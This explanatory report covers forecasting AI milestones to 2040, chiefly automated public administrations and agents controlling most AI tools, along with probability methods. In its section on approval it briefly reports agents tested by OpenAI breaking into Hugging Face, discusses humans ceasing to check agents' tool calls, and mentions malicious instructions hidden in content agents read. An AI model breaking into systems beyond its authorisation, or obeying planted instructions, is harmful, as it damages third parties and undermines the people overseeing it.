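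People who expect extensive automation argue that governments will have little choice. Ageing populations need more services but supply fewer workers and less revenue, so a state that can't find or afford enough caseworkers must process claims another way. PYMNTS calls agentic systems "a structural response to a workforce that can no longer keep up with demand". AI is also improving quickly enough that a system that needs constant supervision in 2026 may need very little by 2032.

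Some governments are already planning for savings. The Dutch government wants to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15%, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). The plan relies on AI and exempts the police and defence. Canada is cutting 28,000 public service jobs by 2029 while spending C$1 billion on AI and digital services. However, it announced the cuts a year before the new spending.

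Retirements would let an agency shrink without dismissing anyone. UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965* quotes an official saying that nearly half of federal employees are within ten years of retirement age. Pew's figures imply that about 8.4% of the federal workforce left in 2024, before the cuts began. An agency that hired no one would need to lose slightly more, 9.4% a year, to reach the 25% limit by 2040. If it waited until the start of 2032 for capable software, then stopped hiring and lost 8.4% a year, it would still have about 49% of its staff at the start of 2040. Departures would probably slow once hiring stopped, since new recruits tend to leave more often than established staff.

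Sceptics reply that an agency needs more than a capable system. It must also find a legal basis, run a tender, connect the software to old records and answer appeals, and any of these can take years. In the Netherlands, experts say many tasks are still hard to automate, and union resistance could make the cuts difficult to carry out. Pieroni and Rossello Roig add that public managers face job protection, fixed pay scales and political oversight, so they can't adjust staff as freely as private firms can.

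Resh and colleagues argue that even the clerical jobs most open to substitution still need people to handle exceptions, check compliance and answer for final decisions. They used a language model to score several hundred federal occupations. On average, AI's potential to replace human tasks scored 2.38, below the 3.56 for its potential to support people's existing skills. They call the method a prototype that still needs validation, and the scores concern the near term, so they are weak evidence about 2040. Their point about accountability could hold for longer, because better software doesn't settle who must answer for its decisions.

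Citizens' own AI agents could also use up the savings by creating new demand, which PA Consulting's *How can government prepare for agentic flooding?* calls "agentic flooding". If filing an appeal takes a minute instead of an evening, many more people will do it. Software might handle the extra messages cheaply, but each appeal that requires an official adds to the remaining work.

The optimists' arguments are strongest on AI's capability and governments' motives for adopting it, and weaker on how many jobs would be cut. Even if the Dutch plan succeeds in full, it would deliver only a fifth of the job cuts the milestone requires, although a single agency could shrink much more than the national average.

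### Multiplying the steps

The following inputs are illustrative. They don't come from a survey or a model, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones. Suppose she gives capability a probability of 0.8. If the capability exists, she gives a suitable law 0.6. If both are in place, she gives adoption 0.5, and if a large body has adopted the software throughout, she gives the fall in staff 0.5. Her estimate for the milestone is

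0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%.

Small changes in the inputs have a large combined effect:

| Inputs | Capability | Law | Adoption | Staffing | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 0.1 lower | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 6% |
| Starting values | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Each 0.1 higher | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 23% |

People can rarely tell whether their own probability for something is 0.5 or 0.6, yet shifting all four inputs by 0.1 in the same direction nearly doubles or halves the result. Such a shift is quite likely, because someone who is a little too pessimistic about AI in general will be too pessimistic at every step. The forecaster should therefore publish the range from 6% to 23% alongside the 12% estimate.

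Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have happened, or the forecaster will count the same obstacle twice. Of 100 imagined futures, 80 have capable software, 48 of those also have a suitable law, 24 of those also reach full adoption, and staff numbers fall far enough in 12 of those. Staff numbers also fall that far in three other futures, for example because a government abolishes most of an agency's work, so the overall chance of such a fall is 15%. If she used 0.15 as her last factor instead of 0.5 (12 out of 24), the product would drop from 12% to 3.6%. The 15% is low mainly because many futures lack the software, the law or the adoption, and her earlier factors already exclude those futures.

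The adoption factor should also depend on when capable software arrives. Suppose that full adoption by 2040 has a 70% chance if the software arrives by 2031, but only 20% if it arrives later. If it arrives by 2031 in 60% of the futures with capable software and a suitable law, the adoption factor is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.5. If the software does arrive by 2031, the forecaster should raise the capability factor to 1 and the adoption factor to 0.7. She may also need to raise the staffing factor, because agencies will have more years to shrink.

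Long chains tend to push estimates down. Suppose she divides adoption into a budget, a tender, a contract, a transfer of data and a retraining programme, and gives each 0.8. Each factor seems high, but their product is 0.33, and her estimate for the milestone falls from 12% to about 8%. To keep adoption at 0.5, the five factors would have to average about 0.87. An agency that has paid for a system and moved its data will very probably train its staff, so 0.98 might be reasonable for the last factor. People seldom give such high values when they are thinking about what could go wrong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

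A chain can also leave out other ways to reach the same result. A parliament might replace a complicated benefit with a flat payment that ordinary software could handle without any advance in AI. The capability step covers this if panelists know that it includes all software and simpler rules, but a panelist who pictures only a very capable AI system will give too low a probability.

When every member of a panel estimates every step, the organiser should multiply each person's probabilities together before pooling the results. Suppose one member gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Both put the combined chance at 18%, but averaging their answers for each step first gives 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%. If specialists estimate only their own steps, the organiser must tell them what to assume about the other steps.

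Each member should also estimate the probability of the whole milestone directly, before seeing the product of her factors. If her direct estimate is 30% and her factors imply 12%, at least one of those figures doesn't match what she believes. She may have forgotten the need for a new law when estimating directly, or ignored the conditions when choosing the factors. The organiser should show her both figures and let her revise either.

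## Estimating the chance that agents control most AI tools

Agents could come to control most AI tools without any organisation changing as much as the benefits agency would have to. How likely this is by 2040 depends on whether "control" means that one system can operate most tools, that agents make most tool calls, or that most tool calls go ahead without a person's approval.

### How an agent operates a tool

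Consider again the woman who asks an agentic system to arrange her move to Lisbon. Her new lease is in Portuguese. The system consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. CIANum's *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026), a note from a French advisory council on digital policy, calls the part that puts the actions in order the orchestration layer. The system works in a loop:

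1. The program gives the model the woman's goal and a list of tools, with a description of what each one does and what information it needs.
2. The model selects a tool, in this case a translation service.
3. The model writes a structured call, a short text in a fixed format with the tool's name, the file and the two languages. The model can't run anything itself, so the program reads the call, checks that the system has permission and sends it to the service.
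4. The program adds the English lease to the text the model is working from.
5. The model decides what to do next. It can call another tool, ask the woman a question or finish. The lease requires a deposit by Friday, so it prepares a call to her bank.

A person may have to approve the plan before the loop starts, an individual call before the program sends it, or the final result. Only approval of individual calls counts in the draft question about authority. CIANum describes a bank where one agent collects a customer's identity documents, another checks them and a third prepares a credit decision, which a person then validates. Any AI tools those agents call still run without individual approval.

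CIANum also warns that errors accumulate over consecutive steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a 30-step job correctly only about 55% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors.

### What one system can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how difficult a task agents can complete, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its software tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent is usually several times faster.

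Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. If we take both figures as exact, the odds of success on METR's type of curve equal 16 hours divided by the length of the task, so they are 4 to 1 for a four-hour task and 1 to 4 for a 64-hour one. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. But the calculation illustrates why an organisation that can tolerate few mistakes can delegate only much shorter tasks.

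The horizons themselves are uncertain. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

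Extending the trend to 2040 is also risky because the next doubling of task length may be harder than the last. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models progressed from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, unlike much office work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models still do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

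Companies' records of real work give lower success rates than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

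Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times longer than his figure for OpenAI. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, so even at one doubling a year, agents would reach the projected length by late 2031. Naam's figures therefore count strongly against forecasts of full automation by 2027, but much less against forecasts for 2040.

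Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Operating an AI tool is much easier than doing an employee's job. A person needs only minutes to send a letter to a translation model or an invoice to a program that reads it, so many such tasks would fall within even Naam's horizons. Some tools have no interface for other software, but agents are learning to use ordinary screens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. An agent that can operate most tools with 80% reliability may already be close, but 99% reliability might take much longer.

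### Agents' share of the calls

The best public data on agents' tool calls come from one company, Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that the company's model Claude made in customers' software. Nearly half were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and other business uses each made up no more than a few percent.

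This sample doesn't show what share of all calls to AI tools come from agents. Anthropic counts any AI system that uses tools as an agent, so every call in the sample came from one. Many of the calls also ran code or edited files, using programs that aren't AI tools under the draft definition. Surveys of whether companies use agents don't show this share either, because they count a firm with one small trial the same as a firm with thousands of agents.

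People with easy access to agents can use them heavily, as OpenAI's researchers do. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. They are probably among the heaviest users anywhere, so their usage is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

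A small group of such users could generate most of an organisation's tool calls. Suppose 1,000 office workers each make 20 calls a day to AI tools, and 50 of them also run agents that make 500 tool calls a day per worker. The agents then make 25,000 calls a day, and people make 20,000. But if only a tenth of the agents' calls go to AI tools, agents make 2,500 calls to AI tools, or 11% of all such calls. More than 400 of the 1,000 workers would have to run agents this heavily before agents made most of the calls to AI tools.

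Ordinary software may be a bigger obstacle than human users. An email provider can run a trained spam filter on every message, and a shop's website can use a trained model to choose which products to show each visitor. If these count as calls to AI tools, they could add billions a day to the total, though no person or agent decides to make them. It is unclear whether the draft includes a provider's calls to its own models, so an organiser should settle this before asking for probabilities.

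### Approval and interruption

Anthropic's data on authority come mainly from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or the user interrupts it. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is still supervision, but the calls they only watch count as unapproved under the draft question.

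In Anthropic's wider sample of tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person where there was none. A person could also be involved without approving the specific call. At least 27% of the calls therefore seem to have gone ahead without individual approval, and the real share could be far higher. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in simple ones (87%).

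These data are from late 2025 and early 2026. Programmers can test an agent's work more easily than lawyers or doctors can, so people in other professions may keep approving calls for longer. But checking every call soon becomes impractical. If an agent makes one tool call every 30 seconds, 5.7 agent-days produce about 5,500 calls. A researcher who spent five seconds on each would need more than seven and a half hours a day to approve them.

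People may also stop reading approval requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for them. The programmer Simon Willison considers "confirmation fatigue" a real problem and prefers an automatic mode to constant requests, although he worries about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. A company could require approval for those actions and let the other 99.2% go ahead without it. Its agents would then have almost complete authority as measured by the number of calls, but people would still decide every action that couldn't be undone.

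Even so, unapproved agent calls must make up more than half of all calls. If agents make 60% of all calls, more than five-sixths of their calls must be unapproved. If they make 90%, the required share drops to more than five-ninths.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI has since limited its specialised cybersecurity model to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

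So far, this seems to have done little to slow the use of agents, at least within OpenAI, where the median researcher's use rose sharply three months after the break-in. It could do more to limit agents' authority, because a worried company can keep its agents but restrict what they may do on their own. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra always stayed within the authorised target in a test based on the incident, but the test was OpenAI's own and covered only one kind of situation. After a more damaging incident, legislators might require approval for whole classes of action.

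### One coordinating agent or many services

How many calls agents make by 2040 will depend partly on how companies sell AI. General agents may coordinate most other software. The woman moving to Lisbon wants a home, a bank account and a school place, and doesn't want to compare translation models. An agent that already has access to her budget and diary can choose the tools for her, and each new tool makes it more useful. The agent can also save money by passing simple steps to cheaper models. PYMNTS reports that Meta has released a model for repetitive agent tasks at $0.10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), leaving the planning to a larger model.

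Those calls count towards the milestone if the agent chooses the cheaper model as a separate service. They don't count if the developer built the model into the agent, because the draft excludes the models an agent runs on. Two products that work almost identically could therefore contribute very different numbers of calls.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, described a different future in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he called "comprehensive AI services". Many separate AI services, each with a limited task, would together cover an ever wider range of work, and people would direct their use. Some services would develop new ones, so the whole system could become extremely capable without any single agent pursuing broad goals of its own.

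The best argument for this model is that limited services are easier to test and control. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program against known diagnoses, replace it if it fails and hold its supplier to a contract. If one agent reads the X-ray, updates the record and orders the treatment, the hospital must test all the ways those steps could combine. A customer who already has a reliable service for each step may see little reason to take on that extra risk.

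Since 2025, developers have moved towards general models. The same model can now write software, search the web and fill in forms, whereas Drexler's picture would allow a separate product for each task. But people still direct much of the work, as he expected. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's researchers used models mainly as assistants, although there were signs that models would soon contribute more autonomously. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the finding. OpenAI staff said they were still better than AI at choosing promising research directions, but one doubted this would last.

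Agents could make most tool calls under Drexler's model, because a service with a narrow task can still choose its own tools, and those choices would count as agents' calls. Calls would not count if people or fixed scripts connected the services. Agents' share of calls should therefore be larger if general agents become the usual way to reach other software, but human direction alone wouldn't keep it below half.

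### Ranking the three readings

Ability is the most probable of the three by 2040 because a single laboratory can demonstrate it, no customer has to change anything, and the tasks are short. The main risks are a very strict pass mark and tools that outsiders can't access.

The second factor is use. People can make only so many calls in a day, while a company can start more agents whenever they are worth the cost. But agents must outnumber scripts and other ordinary software as well as people, across the twenty largest providers together and not just among programmers.

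Authority is the least probable, since it can't be more probable than use, but it could be nearly as probable. If agents make most calls, there will probably be too many for people to check one by one. Liability, new laws or another serious incident could still keep the calls agents make without approval below half of all calls.

The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any survey or expert. Both forecasters give ability a 95% probability, and both think that if agents make most of the calls, there is a 60% chance that unapproved agent calls also exceed half of all calls. They differ only on whether calls such as those to the spam filter count.

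| Reading of "control" | Forecaster who leaves out background software | Forecaster who includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 95% | 95% |
| Use | 50% | 15% |
| Authority | 30% | 9% |

A headline that "agents will control most AI tools by 2040" could refer to any of these six figures.

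## Reading and updating a probability for 2040

A reader who knows which meaning of "control" a headline refers to can still misread the probability.

### Common misreadings

It is a mistake to read a median as a consensus, because a panel can have a median even when no two members agree, like the five experts in the pooling example, whose median was 30%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes showing the range of opinion by shading the band that holds the middle half of the ESPAI respondents' individual curves. Earlier charts showed a random selection of curves, which doesn't measure that range.

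People also read a probability below 50% as "no", though an event with a 30% chance is slightly more likely than two heads in two coin tosses. Putting the number into words can cause the opposite mistake. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) give an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that landing Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they wrote to President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

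In ESPAI, the researchers' date of 2116 for the automation of all occupations refers only to when automation will be feasible. Even specialists sometimes confuse this with when it will be in use. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that the date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Anyone who relies on that description will wrongly think that 2116 already allows for slow procurement, new laws and resistance from staff.

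### Forecasts with a condition

LEAP's median year for AGI, 2050, is too early if read without its condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. On a straight line between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, that happens in about 2057.

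The 40% is approximate because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The two invented panels below each have three people, and in both the median answers are 80% and 50%.

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Panel B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
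| | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

The median of the last column is 45% for panel A and 25% for panel B, although multiplying the medians gives 40% for both. The institute could settle the matter by multiplying each respondent's two answers and publishing the median of the products.

Even that figure would be the chance that the panel reaches a particular verdict, which may differ from the chance of the event itself. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that someone who gives a 50% chance that a panel will choose an answer may think the event has even odds, or may think the panel chooses at random.

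Readers can easily miss some conditions because they appear in a survey's instructions, as in ESPAI's question about tasks, or in a report's introduction. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and they list what could end them: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation.

If a panel gives a milestone a 30% chance on the assumption that no government slows AI down, a reader who wants an overall probability has to account for the possibility that one does. Suppose she puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%, and the milestone's chance in that case at 15%. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 15%, or 24%. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about restricted AI releases doesn't measure the chance of a slowdown, because one delayed release need not slow the whole field.

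### Two milestones at once

A consultant might predict that by 2040 agents will control most AI tools and a large public administration will run mostly on software. Suppose the agent milestone has a 50% chance and the administration milestone 20%. The chance of both can't exceed 20%, because both can't happen unless the administration milestone does. It could be as low as zero, because probabilities that add up to less than 100% allow the milestones to occur in entirely different futures. It is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, only if the milestones are independent, meaning that reaching one doesn't change the chance of reaching the other.

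The two milestones probably aren't independent, since both require capable AI that organisations trust. To estimate the chance of both, a forecaster can ask how likely the administration milestone is if agents do control most tools. If her answer is 32%, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.32, or 16%. The other 4 percentage points of the administration milestone's 20% come from futures in which agents don't control most tools, so its chance in those futures is 0.04 ÷ 0.5, or only 8%. The chance of at least one milestone is 20% + 50% − 16%, or 54%.

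*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that simpler models of cybersecurity risk often treat linked events as independent or nearly so. A forecaster who treated the two milestones here as independent would put the chance of both at 10% instead of 16%.

### When nothing has happened yet

A forecast for 2040 should change as the years pass, even without any news. The simplest rule is to assume the same chance every year. If a milestone has a 30% chance over the 14 years from the end of 2026, the chance of not reaching it is 70%, and the yearly chance h satisfies (1 − h)¹⁴ = 0.7, so h = 1 − 0.7^(1/14), or about 2.5%. If AI hasn't reached the milestone after seven years, the chance of reaching it in the remaining seven is 1 − 0.7^(1/2), or about 16%.

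The result depends heavily on when the forecaster expected the milestone. All three forecasts below started at 30% for 2040.

| How the forecaster spread the 30% | Chance by the end of 2033 | Chance left for 2040 if nothing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly early | 20% | 12.5% |
| Same chance every year | 16% | 16% |
| Mostly late | 5% | 26% |

A constant yearly rate suits events such as atomic decay, because an atom's chance of decaying next year doesn't depend on its age. AI milestones, however, usually follow years of cumulative work. No large agency could replace its systems and lose three quarters of its staff by the end of 2027, so the chance for that year is close to zero, while the chance in 2038 may be several per cent. If there is still no automated agency in 2030, that will therefore be very weak evidence against there being one in 2040. If there is still none in 2036, the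 evidence will be strong, because an agency that still had all its 2026 staff would have to shrink by 29% a year to reach a quarter of that number by 2040.

AI abilities can also appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how common such jumps are. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which some jumps disappeared when researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. A constant yearly chance fits neither pattern, because steady progress should raise the chance gradually and a sudden new ability could raise it within months.

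### Indicators before 2040

Forecasters should change a probability more in response to news than to the passage of time, and they can decide in advance which news would matter. The table lists three proposed indicators, with dates, for each milestone.

| Milestone | Deadline | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | End of 2028 | A body on the list signs a contract for software that will settle most of its cases |
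| Administration | End of 2030 | A body on the list settles at least half of a year's cases by software, without an official working on them |
| Administration | End of 2032 | A body on the list handles its 2026 caseload equally well with no more than 70% of its 2026 staff, including contractors |
| Agents: capability | End of 2030 | A model reaches an 80% horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks |
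| Agents: use | End of 2029 | At least five of the twenty largest providers publish the agents' share of calls, and it exceeds a quarter at most of them |
| Agents: authority | End of 2030 | An audit of customers at one of those providers finds that most agent calls went ahead without individual approval |

The 70% limit is generous, because an agency that only just met it at the end of 2032 would still have to lose about 12% of its staff each year to reach 25% by 2040.

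In LEAP's forecasts for the eight-hour horizon, the median expert gave even odds of reaching it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. A model that reached it would probably have a 50% horizon well beyond 16 hours, so METR will need longer tasks to measure it reliably.

A good indicator is a change that is much more likely in futures that reach the milestone than in futures that don't. A rise in the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI is a poor indicator, because it will probably happen in nearly all futures. LEAP's experts expected the share to double from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2027, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*.

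Suppose a forecaster gives the administration milestone a 12% probability. She expects software to settle half of an agency's cases by 2030 in 50% of the futures that reach the milestone and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 futures, 120 reach the milestone, and 60 of those have this indicator. Another 88 have the indicator but don't reach the milestone. If the indicator occurs, her probability should rise to 60 out of 148, or about 41%. If it doesn't, her probability should fall to about 7%, because 60 of the remaining 852 futures still reach the milestone. Writing down both figures in 2026 makes it harder for her to claim in 2031 that the result confirms what she already believed.

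Jackson and colleagues describe Bayesian networks, which link many such calculations and update every estimate when new data arrive. They warn that experts struggle to provide well-calibrated inputs. A panel of ten probably needs only three indicators and a spreadsheet.

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reviewing a plan, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against attaching an automatic response to a trigger, because its importance may depend on unforeseen circumstances. A trigger should therefore prompt a new estimate and a meeting rather than an automatic response such as a hiring freeze.

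### Scoring forecasts before 2040

An organiser can also use indicators to score her panelists years before 2040. The usual measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In Friedman and colleagues' example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Syria's president will lose office by a certain date. She scores 0.16 if he does and 0.36 if he doesn't. Averaging the scores over many questions gives the average squared error that Sevilla used to compare pooling rules.

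The score rewards panelists for reporting what they believe. If a panelist believes that an indicator has a 30% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she answers 10% or 50% instead, her expected score is 0.25, which is worse.

A good score on forecasts for 2030 is only modest evidence of skill at forecasting 2040. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may not be on long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier failed predictions.

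Exaggerating small probabilities also barely affects a forecaster's score. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first gets the better Brier score. A panelist who gives the administration milestone 1% when 0.01% would be right could therefore have an excellent record.

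### Checking answers against each other

An organiser doesn't have to wait for any outcome to find contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describe tests for AI systems that make forecasts, and most of them work equally well on people:

- **Negation:** the chance that AI reaches the milestone and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.
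- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.
- **Consequence:** if one event implies another, it can't be more likely. Five automated agencies can't be more likely than one.
- **Conditional probability:** the chance of two events together must equal the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first.

In the last test, an organiser compares a panelist's direct estimate for the administration milestone with the product of the probabilities given for its steps.

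Simply forcing the numbers to agree can make them less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) took clusters of related questions, had a language model answer each, and used the model's written reasoning to reconcile the answers. This improved both consistency and accuracy. A human panelist can do the same by rereading her reasons before deciding which figure to change. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, since giving every milestone a 0% chance would also pass every test.

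### Old answers in new reports

The date on a survey report can be much later than the date of its answers. LEAP collected its forecasts on science between 18 August and 15 September 2025 and released them eight weeks later, on 10 November. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish ESPAI's December 2024 answers. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues therefore described ESPAI's 2023 round, which gave a date of 2047, as the most recent large expert survey, because the newer answers, which gave 2042, were still unpublished. They also cite the 2023 round as a 2025 publication because Grace and colleagues' article appeared in a journal that October.

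A forecast can become outdated within a few weeks. When LEAP opened its survey on AGI on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes, somewhat less than Naam's four hours. Most of the increase expected by the end of the year had therefore been measured before the survey closed, but people who answered in April couldn't take it into account.

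A reader can update an old forecast by finding out when the survey was conducted, listing what has happened since, and checking whether the respondents expected it. Subtracting the same number of years from every date would be a mistake, because rapid progress on software tasks is weaker evidence about staffing than about AI agents.

### The charge of false precision

Some critics think nobody should give such numbers to a government. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case about estimates of human extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past cases, as a car insurer does, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, and that an estimate with neither is a guess. They don't think a good record of forecasting elections makes a guess about extinction trustworthy. They also object on democratic grounds that a government owes people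 an explanation for the burdens it imposes on them, and that a forecaster's number doesn't provide one.

Their argument applies only partly to the two milestones. Automating an agency has imperfect precedents in large computer projects and past staff cuts, but human extinction has none. Several steps towards either milestone will also have known outcomes before 2040. The democratic objection applies in full, because a caseworker who loses her job deserves a better reason than a panel's estimate of 30%. A ministry should publish the panel's reasons along with its probability.

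Friedman and colleagues tested the more general objection that no analyst can really tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. They took 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament, rounded them into categories as coarse as vague language, and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", the average score got 31% worse. With three it got 12% worse, and with seven about 2% worse. Superforecasters' scores got about 40% worse on average even with seven categories.

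The exact figures therefore contained information that converting them to words would have lost. But people made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. The small loss with seven categories suggests most panels could round a 2040 estimate to the nearest five percentage points without losing much, unless the probability is very small.

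*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a Metaculus employee, adds that numbers can complement scenarios and let people see over time who forecasts well. Metaculus has an interest in the matter, but the point about accountability is sound, because nobody can score a phrase like "a fair chance".

Another criticism is that a single probability does not show how little the forecaster knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of someone who has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. She might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides she has seen. But she knows only that at least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do. Lohn calls the 1/6 her Belief and the 4/6 the Plausibility of a star, and the gap between them measures her ignorance.

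He suggests asking experts separately how certain they are that an event will happen and how certain they are that it won't. A panelist might be 5% certain that a large administration will be automated and 60% certain that it won't, which leaves 35% for ignorance. Her Belief is 5%, and her Plausibility is 40%, the sum of her Belief and her ignorance. If another panelist had the same Belief but a Plausibility of 10%, the organiser would know that more evidence could change the first panelist's mind much more. These answers should accompany a probability rather than replace it, because a ministry that has to choose still needs to know how much weight to give the unknown part.

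### Acting on a range

Often a planner doesn't need an exact probability. If a measure costs C whatever happens and saves B if AI reaches the milestone, it pays on average when the probability is above C / B. The illustrative inputs for the administration milestone gave a range from 6% to 23%. A ministry could compare that range with the threshold for each measure, using invented costs such as these:

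| Measure | Cost | Saving if the milestone is reached | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to end the computer contract early | €2 million | €80 million | 2.5% |
| Retraining for all caseworkers | €12 million | €80 million | 15% |
| An immediate end to recruitment | €60 million | €120 million | 50% |

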